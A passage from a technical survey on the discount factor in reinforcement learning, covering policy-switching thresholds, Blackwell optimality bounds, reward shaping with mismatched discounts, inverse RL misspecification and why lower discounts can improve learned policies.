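However, the reward in this example changes whenever γ changes. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 also raises the reward for looping from 0.9 to 0.99, so the example compares different tasks. To find out what a higher discount does to one task, suppose the reward has a fixed value c below 1. The loop is then better than finishing when

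(−1 + γc)/(1 − γ²) > −1 − γ.

Multiplying out and dividing by γ reduces this to γ² + γ < 1 + c, so the threshold is

γ = (−1 + √(5 + 4c))/2.

For c = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.966. At γ = 0.96, looping returns −1.73 and finishing returns −1.96, so the agent loops. At γ = 0.97, looping returns −2.15 and finishing returns −1.97, so the agent finishes. The threshold is 0.9967 for c = 0.99 and 0.99967 for c = 0.999. In each case, the threshold is about a third as far from 1 as c is.

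Raising γ therefore solves the problem in each of these tasks. Still, no γ below 1 is safe for all tasks, because a task with c = γ produces an endless loss. For any given finite task, Blackwell's theorem guarantees a policy that is optimal at every γ sufficiently close to 1.

When there are finitely many tasks of limited length, one discount can also be safe for all of them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses discounting to shorten language models' answers, takes the largest of the tasks' critical discounts. Any γ between that value and 1 works for every task. A designer who knows all the training tasks can in principle rely on this, but the guarantee does not cover a new task with a longer delay.

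### A bound on the loss, and a repair

When the learner trains with a discount, the bound that Yin and colleagues give for the lost undiscounted return also includes the term

2·L·√ξ·(1−γ)·M,

where L is the longest possible episode and M is a limit on the size of the learned values. The number ξ measures how poorly the training data cover the states and actions that policies might reach, and its best possible value is 1. Better training leaves this term unchanged, because a perfect solution to the discounted problem can still be a bad solution to the undiscounted one.

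In a task of up to 1,000 steps with a single reward of 1 for success, M = 1. Even with ξ = 1, the remaining term is 20 at γ = 0.99, although no policy can lose more than 1. The bound is informative only when γ is above 0.9995.

When the bound is infinite, the theorem gives no guarantee, but raising γ can still work. In the loop task with c = 0.9, for example, L is infinite and every γ from 0.967 up to 1 gives the right policy. Yin and colleagues cite the infinite bound for tasks with endless loops to support their claim that raising γ can be ineffective, but the bound doesn't show this.

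They propose giving the terminal state a value of its own. In their example, a terminal value of 2/γ raises the discounted return for finishing from −1 − γ to −1 + γ, which is higher than the return for looping. On Georgiev and colleagues' line, any bonus above 2.42 for reaching the goal makes the robot finish at γ = 0.9. Without a discount, a fixed bonus adds the same amount to the return of every policy that is certain to finish, so it doesn't change their ranking.

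The size of the bonus still matters during training. Yin and colleagues give a sufficient condition for tasks with only negative rewards. For the line at γ = 0.9, it requires a bonus above about 68, and meeting it guarantees only that the resulting policy is not the worst one. A bonus of 68 would make arriving after four steps instead of five worth about 4.5 discounted points. In a task with several routes, the agent could then choose a shorter route whose total reward is several points lower. Yin and colleagues show that for any two finite episodes of different lengths, some terminal value puts them in the wrong order.

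### Four kinds of distortion

The choice between quick and reliable success has a threshold of the same form as the choice between two certain rewards. If one route succeeds with probability p and another succeeds with a higher probability q but takes k more steps, the agent prefers the quicker route when the discount factor is below (p/q)^(1/k). For the earlier 5-step route that fails one time in ten and the 17-step route that never fails, this threshold is 0.9^(1/12) ≈ 0.991. If the short route failed only one time in a hundred, the threshold would rise to 0.9992, but taking the short route would lower the success rate by only one percentage point.

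The table classifies the examples by what the agent does wrong below the threshold.

| Distortion | Example | Threshold γ | Undiscounted loss below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience for reward | Corridor with two exits | 0.926 | 1 of 2 points |
| Putting off a cost | Six positions on a line | 0.916 | Infinite |
| Looping | Three states, with c = 0.9 | 0.966 | Infinite |
| Preferring quick but less reliable success | 5-step and 17-step routes | 0.991 | 10 percentage points of success |

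These categories overlap. The robot on the line delays its penalties by looping, but an agent can also delay a penalty without a loop. If a repair carries a penalty of 1 now or 2 after 100 steps, the agent delays it at any γ below 0.993, which lowers its undiscounted return by 1.

When two finite rewards or success probabilities are nearly equal, the threshold is close to 1 but the loss is small, so a high threshold does not always mean a serious problem. In a loop, however, a small loss per round accumulates for as long as the episode runs, and a time limit on evaluation can hide most of it. With c = 0.9, the loop loses 0.1 points per round, so its total loss takes about twenty rounds to reach the 2 points for finishing.

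### A choice that switches twice

Moving γ closer to 1 does not always improve the policy. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a two-branch example called the hazard fork. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted return is 50γ − 50γ².

| γ | Left branch | Right branch | Optimal choice |
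|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Left |

The branches are equal at γ ≈ 0.276 and γ ≈ 0.724. Below the first threshold, the discount shrinks both later rewards too much for the right branch to be worth taking. Between the thresholds, the gain of 50 outweighs the discounted loss that follows by enough to make the right branch better. Above the second threshold, the loss counts for enough to make the right branch worse again. At γ = 0.2 the agent therefore chooses correctly, but only because it discounts the gain so heavily. Raising γ to 0.5 makes it switch to the right branch, and its undiscounted return falls from 10 to 0.

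Longer delays move this pattern into the range of discounts that designers normally use. If the gain of 50 arrives after 100 steps and the loss after 200, the thresholds become 0.987 and 0.997. The agent chooses correctly at γ = 0.98, wrongly at 0.99 and correctly again at 0.999. A designer who compared only 0.98 with 0.99 would conclude that a longer horizon makes the policy worse.

For two fixed sequences of rewards, Descartes' rule of signs limits the number of discount thresholds at which the better sequence switches. There can be at most as many thresholds as there are sign changes in the step-by-step difference between the sequences, ignoring zeros. In the hazard fork, the right branch minus the left gives −10, 50, −50, which has two sign changes, so there can be at most two thresholds. In the corridor, walking right minus walking left gives −1 on the first move and 2 on the tenth,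 so there can be at most one. Tasks in which benefits come early and their costs arrive later need more care than tasks in which a single reward is delayed.

### Reward shaping with the wrong discount

A change in γ can also interfere with rewards that the designer has added to help the agent learn. Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards for progress towards a distant goal. These extra rewards can change the optimal policy, for example if the agent can earn them repeatedly by walking in circles. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the standard solution, which Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds the reward

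γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each move from s to s′. The potential might be higher for states closer to the goal.

When the learner uses the same γ as these rewards, the potentials of intermediate states cancel along any path. The first move adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts γΦ(s₁) after discounting. If the terminal state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, so every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

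If the shaping rewards use a discount of γ₁ but the learner uses γ₂, each move leaves an uncancelled reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)·Φ(s′). If γ₁ is greater than γ₂ and the potentials are positive, the agent earns extra reward for staying in states with high potential.

Suppose an agent trains with γ = 0.99. It is in a state with potential 100, next to a goal worth 10, and can either wait or finish. The table shows its discounted returns under three versions of the shaping reward.

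| γ in the shaping reward | Waiting forever | Finishing now | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −100 | −90 | Finish |
| 0.995 | −50 | −90 | Wait |
| 1 | 0 | −90 | Wait |

A mismatch of 0.005 is enough to make the agent stop next to the goal. The same error arises when a designer tunes the training discount but leaves the shaping code unchanged.

Setting both discounts to 1 doesn't fix the problem in this example. The final potential is no longer discounted towards 0, so an agent that waits forever keeps its potential of 100, while an agent that finishes gives it up. Undiscounted shaping therefore requires every episode to end with a potential of 0, even when a time limit ends it. If the shaping used 0.99 and the learner used 1, waiting would lose 1 point per step, so the agent would finish. However, the part of the shaping reward that doesn't cancel would penalise every state in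 proportion to its potential, which could distort other choices.

A designer can in principle change the reward function to compensate for a different discount. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that for each reward function and discount, another reward function gives the same optimal policies at a second discount. If V is the optimal value function at γ, one construction adds (γ − γ′)·V(s′) to the reward for each move to a state s′. The added term replaces the future value that the lower discount γ′ removes. But the designer needs V to compute this term, and finding V means solving the original task first.

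### Inferring a reward under the wrong discount

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the observed behaviour of an agent, often a person. The algorithm has to assume how the agent chooses actions given the reward, including which discount the agent uses. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the assumed discount is wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The result applies wherever actions affect what happens next, and it covers the common assumptions that the agent acts optimally or chooses better actions with higher probability.

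Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), explains the cause with a three-state example. An agent can go from the first state to the last directly or by a detour through the middle state. We can modify any reward function by adding γ₁·x to the reward for the first move of the detour and subtracting x from the reward for the second. At discount γ₁ the two changes cancel, so the original and modified reward functions predict the same behaviour. At discount γ₂ the value of the detour changes by (γ₁ − γ₂)·x.

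With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 1, the detour loses 10 points if x = 1,000 and gains 10 if x = −1,000. A designer cannot tell these two reward functions apart by observing someone who acts on γ = 0.99, but the best route under one can be the opposite of the best route under the other when the designer maximises the undiscounted sum. Skalse and Abate therefore find that no standard method can guarantee correct behaviour after a change of discount, even if the discount assumed during inference was right.

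The 2022 paper suggests that a small error in the discount would produce similar policies, but leaves the question open. The 2024 paper shows that a small error does not guarantee this. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means the rankings are almost unrelated. It proves that for any two different discounts, however close, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

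This is a worst-case result. As the difference between the discounts shrinks, x must grow to have the same effect, so the proof relies on reward functions with very large terms that nearly cancel. An algorithm that favours small or simple rewards may never choose such a function. Skalse and Abate suggest that asking for a guarantee that holds with high probability might avoid the problem. They also suggest restricting the possible reward functions, but this can help only if the true reward function satisfies the restriction.

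Skalse and Abate give one example of such a restriction, in which only a single transition has a nonzero reward. They argue that the discount then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This is true in deterministic tasks for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, because the agent should reach a positive reward as soon as possible, but it isn't true in general when outcomes are random. If the 5-step and 17-step routes both end with the same rewarded move, the best route still changes at γ ≈ 0.991.

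## How close to 1 the discount must be to preserve the optimal policy

### Blackwell's theorem

In 1962, David Blackwell proved that in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. In the corridor with two exits, for example, walking right is optimal at every γ from 0.926 up to 1.

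*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. The proof covers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state, because at any given discount, at least one such policy is optimal.

1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations of all the states form a linear system, (I − γP)v = r. Here P contains the transition probabilities, r the expected rewards and v the values. Cramer's rule gives each value as one determinant divided by another, and both determinants are polynomials in γ.
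2. In any state, two such ratios are equal either at every γ or at only finitely many.
3. There are finitely many policies and states, so there are finitely many crossings, and one of them is the last before γ = 1. Beyond it, no two policies change order. A policy that is optimal at one discount in this final interval is optimal at all of them.

### When another policy ties

A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every discount above some threshold, but an algorithm that solves the task at one of these discounts may still return a different policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik show this with an example in which the agent chooses among three actions, each followed by a fixed sequence of rewards.

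| Action | Rewards | Discounted return | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | 1 − (16/9)·(γ − 3/4)² | 8/9 |

B is better than A when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. From 1/2 upwards, A is optimal. At exactly γ = 3/4, however, C also returns 1, so the algorithm may choose C and lose a ninth of a point of undiscounted return.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In this example it is 3/4, although A is optimal from 1/2 upwards. They point out that earlier papers often overlooked the difference between these two thresholds.

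Exact ties of this kind occur at only finitely many discounts, so a designer is unlikely to choose one by accident, but near-ties cover a wider range. At γ = 0.8, C returns 0.9956, so a value error of 0.005 is enough to make C look better than A.

Trying several discounts can't show that the optimal policy won't change again closer to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of discounts between 0 and 1, there is a task with two policies whose optimal policy changes at exactly those values. An optimal policy that stays the same from γ = 0.9 to 0.999 could still change at 0.9995.

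### General bounds

Grand-Clément and Petrik also give an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor that doesn't require knowing the optimal policy. They assume that all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m. If two policies tie at some γ below 1, that γ is a root of a polynomial whose coefficients become integers when multiplied by a power of m. This polynomial always has a root at γ = 1 as well.

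A root separation theorem gives a minimum distance between two different roots of such a polynomial, based on its degree and the size of its coefficients. No tie can therefore lie closer to 1 than this distance. For n states and reward numerators of size at most r, the result is

γ_bw < 1 − 1/(2·N^(N/2+2)·(L+1)^N),

where γ_bw is the Blackwell discount factor, N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n·r·m^(2n)·4^n.

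For a task with two states, deterministic moves and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bound is about 1 − 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ (N = 3, L = 64), an effective horizon of 26 million steps. Checking the possible choices by hand shows that the Blackwell discount factor of such a task never exceeds 1/2. It equals 1/2 when the agent can either stay where it is for a reward of 0 per step or take a reward of −1 to reach a state that gives 1 per step.

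The much tighter bound in Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, comes from two changes. It compares only policies that differ in a single state, which is enough to find the last threshold and roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. It also replaces γ with the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, so the question becomes how close a root can be to 0. For whole-number rewards of size at most W and transition probabilities with common denominator M, they prove that

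1/ρ_bw ≤ 4·W·M^(n−1)·C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where ρ_bw is the interest rate at the Blackwell discount factor and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The effective horizon is 1/ρ + 1.

| Deterministic task, rewards −1, 0 or 1 | Horizon from the 2023 bound | Horizon from the 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 states | 26 million | 13 |
| 10 states | about 10¹⁵⁴ | 1,849 |

For two states, the newer bound gives γ = 12/13 ≈ 0.923. For ten states, the older bound is so close to 1 that double-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1.

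Some tasks with random transitions need enormous horizons. In an example from Allamigeon and colleagues, the agent can stay put for 0 points or lose 1 point per attempt to reach a state that gives 1 point per step forever. With ten states, an attempt succeeds only if nine one-in-ten chances in a row succeed, so the agent needs about a billion attempts on average. Trying is therefore optimal only when the effective horizon exceeds about a billion steps. The general bound for a task of this size is 1.8 trillion steps, so any better formula based only on n, M and W could lower it by a factor of at most about 1,850.

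The required horizon is less certain for deterministic tasks with rewards of limited size. Its logarithm grows no faster than √n·log n, and in the worst known examples it grows like the cube root of n·log n. Allamigeon and colleagues also corrected another bound published in 2026, which relied on a number theory theorem without one of its necessary conditions.

### Average, total and Blackwell optimality

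As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted value separates into parts of very different sizes. If the policy has the same average reward g from every state, the expansion that Schneckenreither uses is

V_γ(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + e_γ(s).

The bias h(s) is the total amount by which rewards from state s onward exceed g per step. The error term e_γ(s) shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1.

For γ close enough to 1, any difference in average reward outweighs differences in the bias and the error term, so a Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest average. Among policies with that average, it must have the highest bias, and the error term decides between policies that tie on both. Blackwell optimality therefore implies bias optimality, which implies average optimality, but neither converse holds.

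Schneckenreither gives an example with two loops, one with rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other with 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both average 1 point per step, but their biases, measured from where the agent chooses, are 0.5 and −0.5. The difference between their discounted returns is 2/(1+γ), which approaches the difference in bias, 1, as γ approaches 1.

In a task that ends, the average reward is 0 and the bias is the undiscounted total reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore also maximises the total if every policy's total meets Lee and Ryu's finiteness condition. The table applies the criteria to the corridor, with a second, longer route to the right exit added.

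| Criterion | Left exit (1 point) or right exit (2 points) | 10-step or 15-step route to the right exit |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Tie | Tie |
| Total reward | Right exit | Tie |
| Blackwell optimality | Right exit | 10-step route |

When policies tie on undiscounted return, the discount favours the one that earns its reward earlier. If the reward is 1 for success, this selects the fastest of the policies most likely to succeed, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* gives this as its reason for using Blackwell optimality. Negative rewards reverse the preference, so if a repair gives a reward of −1 whenever it happens, the Blackwell-optimal policy delays it for as long as the task allows.

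A designer who doesn't care about such ties can use a shorter horizon. For a deterministic task with 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bounds in Allamigeon and colleagues' paper give horizons of about 670,000 steps for the best average reward and 16 million for the best bias. Their general formula for Blackwell optimality gives 8 × 10²⁹ steps.

### A horizon for a near-optimal average

If an average reward within ε of the best is good enough, the horizon can depend on the span of the bias function instead of the number of states. The span H is the largest bias of any state minus the smallest, under a Blackwell-optimal policy. It is the most total reward the agent can gain or lose by starting in one state rather than another, after allowing for any difference in long-run average reward.

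Suppose the best possible average reward, g*, is the same from every state. A Blackwell-optimal policy then has a discounted value of at least g*/(1−γ) − H from every state, and a policy that is optimal at γ must do at least as well. Averaged over the states that the γ-optimal policy visits in the long run, its discounted value equals its own average reward divided by 1−γ. Its average reward is therefore at most (1−γ)·H below g*, so an effective horizon of H/ε is enough to keep the loss within ε.

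Mahadevan's robot chooses between a 10-step mail loop worth 20 points and a 5-step printer loop worth 5, so the loops average 2 points and 1 point per step. Relative to the junction where the robot chooses, the state just before the mail reward has a bias of 20 − 2 = 18. The first state inside the printer loop has a bias of 5 − 4 × 2 = −3, because its next four steps earn 5 points instead of the 8 they would earn at the best average. The span is therefore 21, and since the loops' averages differ by 1 point per step, the mail loop is guaranteed to be optimal at any horizon above 21 steps. It is in fact optimal whenever γ exceeds about 0.803, which is a horizon of only about 5 steps.

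Earlier rules used the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps a policy takes before the starting state no longer affects the probability of being in each state. In 2021, Jin and Sidford chose γ = 1 − ε/τ, where τ is the longest mixing time of any policy. The span is never more than 8τ and can be far smaller. The robot's loops repeat exactly, so its state always depends on where it started, which makes τ infinite even though the span is 21. In 2022, Wang and colleagues replaced τ with H.

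Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, use γ = 1 − ε/(12H), which leaves room for errors in transition probabilities estimated from samples. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, their method needs S·A·H/ε² samples for S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and no method can do better in the worst case.

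For 100 states, 5 actions, H = 20 and ε = 0.01, the rule gives γ ≈ 0.99996, which corresponds to a horizon of 24,000 steps. The sample formula gives 100 million samples, or 200,000 for each state-action pair. The 2022 analysis, in which the number of samples grows with 1/ε³, would give 10 billion.

If the agent can trap itself, the span alone is not enough to choose the horizon. Zurek and Chen describe a choice between 0.5 points per step forever and 1 point per step with a 1 in 1,000 chance, on each step, of falling into a state that gives 0 forever. The agent correctly chooses the steady 0.5 only when its horizon exceeds 1,001 steps, yet the span is 0, because under the best policy no state gives a one-off gain or loss. Zurek and Chen therefore add to the span H a second quantity, B, the longest expected time before the agent settles into a set of states that it will keep revisiting. With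 a horizon of (B + H)/ε, an exact solution of the discounted problem loses at most 3ε of average reward.

These rules don't help with tasks that end, where every average is 0, but a similar argument works for total reward when no reward is negative. Consider a policy that maximises the undiscounted return. Let L be its expected episode length and U its largest expected remaining return from any state. Discounting lowers this policy's return by at most (1−γ)·L·U. The discounted-optimal policy has at least as high a discounted return, and its undiscounted return is no lower than its discounted one, so it falls short of the maximum undiscounted return by at most (1−γ)·L·U. In the corridor, L = 10 and U = 2, so the loss is below 1 point whenever γ is above 0.95. Taking the wrong exit loses a full point, so the robot must choose the correct one. The exact threshold is 0.926.

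### Unknown spans

A designer rarely knows the span in advance, and sampling may not reveal it. Zurek and Chen (2024) prove that for any number of samples, there are two four-state tasks that no method can reliably distinguish from that many samples, even though one has a span of 1 and the other has an arbitrarily large span. The difference can come from a transition too rare to appear in the data.

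Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, show how to learn a good policy with the same sample complexity without knowing the span H. Their method adjusts the effective horizon automatically, using confidence intervals or lower bounds on the performance of the policies it finds. The theory assumes a simulator that can sample any state and action.

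### Policies that nearly tie

Suppose policy A collects one extra point at the start, while policy B earns θ more points on every step. B is better when θ/(1−γ) > 1, so the horizon 1/(1−γ) must exceed 1/θ steps. This is 1,000 steps for θ = 0.001 and a million for θ = 0.000001. At θ = 0, A is better at every discount factor, so a tiny change in the rewards can eliminate a threshold that was close to 1.

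A learner that has to estimate the rewards and transitions from a finite amount of noisy data cannot prove that θ is exactly 0 rather than slightly positive. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) shows that, in tasks where the agent can reach every state from every other, such a learner can stop and certify its policy with a chosen confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman equations for average reward and bias. The same condition applies whether the goal is an average-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy.

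A learner that can't certify that its policy is optimal can still find an optimal one with probability approaching 1. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats actions as tied when their estimated difference after t steps is below t^(−1/4), then compares them by the next criterion, such as bias. Because this tolerance shrinks to zero more slowly than the sampling error does, the algorithm keeps true ties and eventually detects real differences.

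A near-tie in average reward matters little in a short evaluation. If policy B earns a millionth of a point more per step than policy A, choosing A loses less than one point on average over any evaluation shorter than a million steps. But two policies with nearly equal returns at the training discount can also have very different undiscounted returns.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a small task with a modest repeating reward nearby and a larger one far away. Denis used delayed Q-learning, which guarantees that its policy is probably close to optimal for the chosen discount. Denis first set γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the exact threshold, with an error tolerance of 0.05. All five runs ended with the policy that takes the nearby reward, even though each used about 26 billion samples. The values of the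 two policies differed by only about 0.0005, so either policy satisfied the guarantee.

At γ = 0.85, about 0.003 above the threshold, all five runs found the distant reward. The difference in value was still only 0.0025, well below the runs' tolerance of 0.1, so the guarantee does not explain the success. Moving further above the threshold helped in this task, but the experiment doesn't show how large a margin other tasks need.

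Denis also proposes a measure called Blackwell regret, the difference in value between a Blackwell-optimal policy and the learned one, both evaluated at the training discount or the threshold, whichever is higher. This can miss the whole loss. If the robot in the corridor trains at γ = 0.9 and walks left, the comparison uses γ ≈ 0.926, where both exits are worth exactly 1. The robot's Blackwell regret is therefore 0, although it has lost half the available points. For an undiscounted specification, the difference in undiscounted return is the better measure.

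### Infinite and uncertain tasks

Blackwell's proof applies only to a finite set of policies. Suppose, for example, that an agent can wait any number of steps k before leaving, and earns k/(k+1) points when it leaves. The best wait is about 10 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 100 at γ = 0.9999, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1. No policy is optimal for all discounts near 1, so there is no Blackwell discount factor. Raising γ still helps, because the undiscounted return of the chosen policy approaches 1, the upper limit.

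The theorem can also fail in robust MDPs, where the designer knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and optimizes for the worst case. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) show that a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist when the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. However, for any positive tolerance, some policy stays within that tolerance of optimal at every discount close enough to 1. If the set of possible probabilities has finitely many corners, as when upper and lower limits define it, Grand-Clément and Petrik's earlier argument still applies and a robust Blackwell discount factor exists.

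## Why a lower discount can score better on the undiscounted task

In practice, a policy trained for a short horizon sometimes earns a higher undiscounted return than one trained for the true horizon. If an algorithm could solve every discounted problem exactly, the shorter horizon would be unnecessary, because setting γ close enough to 1 would lose nothing on the undiscounted task.

Tetris is an early example. A removed line is worth the same at any point in the game, so the task's γ is 1. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained Tetris players by approximate value iteration, which computes each value from a fixed list of board features. They trained ten players for each discount and scored each on 100 games. The players removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88.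 A line takes 2.5 pieces on average, so the games at the lower discounts lasted about 50,000 pieces, although the effective horizon was only six to eight pieces.

### Two parts of the loss

A learned policy's undiscounted return can fall short of the best possible for two reasons. Training optimizes a discounted objective, and even a policy that is exactly optimal for that objective may have a lower undiscounted return than the best policy. The rest of the shortfall comes from estimation error, which keeps the learner from finding the discounted optimum exactly.

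Suppose the best possible score is 100. Training at γ = 1 optimizes the task's actual objective, so it loses no points to a mismatched objective, but it might lose 30 to estimation error. Training at γ = 0.99 might lose 5 points to the mismatch and 10 to estimation error. The discounted learner then scores 85 and the undiscounted one 70.

Petrik and Scherrer bound both parts. Let γ be the task's discount, β the lower training discount and R the largest reward, with no reward negative. They assume that each backup adds an error of at most a fraction ε of R/(1−β), the largest possible discounted return. The loss is then at most

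R·(1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−β)) + 2βε·R/(1−β)³.

The first term comes from the changed objective and falls as β rises towards γ. The second is the usual bound on amplified errors and grows quickly as β approaches 1. With γ = 0.9, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the full bound is 180 at β = 0.9 and about 69 at its lowest point, β ≈ 0.77.

No policy in this example can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative about training at the true discount. The best β depends only on ε. For ε = 0.01, it is 0.77 whether the task's γ is 0.9 or 0.9999, and in the second case the bound allows a loss of almost the entire return. Petrik and Scherrer themselves call such bounds loose. In any fixed task, the loss from approximation cannot grow faster than 1/(1−β), so the cube in the second term exaggerates the benefit of a lower discount.

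They therefore propose another explanation for Tetris, based on how often rewards arrive. A player removes a line only every few pieces, but the learner makes an approximation error at every step. Lowering the discount should then reduce the accumulated error by more than it reduces the reward the learner counts.

However, the supporting calculation is a weak predictor. With γ = 0.99 in place of Tetris's true discount, it predicts a gain from lowering the discount by 0.1 or more only if ε, which here measures the error of the final policy, is at least about 0.4. This corresponds to an error of 40 points, about the same as the highest possible discounted return under the same assumptions. The Tetris result is much stronger evidence than either bound.

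### Overfitting to a small sample

Limited data can have the same effect as limited features. Suppose action A earns 1.2 points and action B earns 1. After either action, the agent has a 50% chance of earning one more point on the next step, and then the episode ends. A's expected return is 0.2 points higher than B's at every γ.

A learner that doesn't know these chances tries each action four times and counts how often the extra point follows. It chooses B if B's count is high enough to make up for the 0.2 points.

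| γ | Extra successes B needs in the sample | Chance of wrongly choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Impossible with four tries | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 36% |

With 400 tries of each action, the mistake becomes very unlikely even at γ = 1, so the short horizon no longer helps. A short horizon can also make the learner choose the worse action. If B always led to the extra point and A never did, B would be better by 0.8 points, but a learner with γ below 0.2 would choose A no matter how much data it had.

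Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) turn this into a general argument in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their learner estimates the transition probabilities from data and plans as if the estimates were exact. They fix the rewards and count the policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, barring ties, because the best immediate reward doesn't depend on the transitions. As γ rises, the set of such policies can only grow. With S states and A actions, there are A^S policies in total, and the set contains at least A^(S−2) of them when γ is close enough to 1, unless every state offers the same highest reward.

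Raising the discount factor never shrinks the set of policies that are optimal under some transitions, because changing the transitions can offset the increase. Suppose that at γ = 0.99 the agent stays where it is with probability 0.909 at each step and otherwise moves as before. The policies then rank exactly as they did at γ = 0.9 without the added delay, so any policy that was optimal at 0.9 under the original transitions is optimal at 0.99 under the delayed ones.

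A learner that chooses among more policies is more likely to find one that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data. Jiang and colleagues prove that with n samples of each state and action, the loss at a task discount γ_e is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

R·(1/(1−γ_e) − 1/(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²)·√(ln(2·S·A·|Π_γ|/δ)/(2n)),

where |Π_γ| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term is the same as Petrik and Scherrer's. The second shrinks as n grows, so more data favours a higher training discount.

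With 10 states and 2 actions, |Π_γ| is at most 2^10 = 1,024. If we use that maximum and set δ = 0.05, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of about √n/10 steps, where n is the number of samples per state-action pair. This horizon is 10 steps for 10,000 samples and 100 steps for a million, so doubling it takes four times as much data.

In practice, learners need far less data than the bound suggests. The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks of this size, with γ_e = 0.99 and data sets of 5 to 50 recorded ten-step paths. Even the largest data sets had only about 25 samples per state-action pair, and choosing γ by the bound would give γ = 0 for that amount of data. The best discount, averaged over tasks and data sets, rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65. It also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual task.

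These tasks suited short horizons because each action led to one of five states chosen at random from ten, so the effect of a bad choice soon faded. Changing the objective by training with a low discount factor therefore reduced performance only slightly. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studies this loss separately and relates it to the structure of the rewards and transitions.

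Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when planning with an accurate simulator but limited computation. They used UCT, an algorithm that simulates many possible futures before each move, and scored it by the undiscounted sum of rewards on the RockSample benchmark. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated paths rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

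### A penalty on large values

Many algorithms learn values directly, without estimating transition probabilities. For these, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a lower discount is the same as an explicit penalty. Temporal-difference learning changes the value of a state, V, in proportion to r + γV′ − V, where V′ is the value of the next state. If the task's own discount is 1, we can rewrite this as

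r + γV′ − V = γ·[r/γ + V′ − V − ((1−γ)/γ)·V].

The bracket contains an undiscounted update with slightly larger rewards. The last term in the bracket pulls V towards zero, exactly as a penalty of ((1−γ)/(2γ))·V² in the training loss would. The factor γ in front reduces the learning rate. The penalty's coefficient is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.056 at γ = 0.9.

Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularization. It makes estimates less sensitive to chance variation but introduces a systematic error. The identity holds for any amount of data, so it explains how a lower discount acts but not whether it will help.

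In one experiment, Amit and colleagues trained policies in small grid worlds, using eight ten-step paths in each of five rounds. They measured loss as the difference between the learned policy's values and the best possible values, at a task discount of 0.99. The loss was 58 with no regularization, 52 with a lower discount alone, and about 50 with a penalty on the squared size of the stored values at γ = 0.99. Using both methods reduced it to 47. A designer can therefore get much of the reduction in loss without shortening the horizon.

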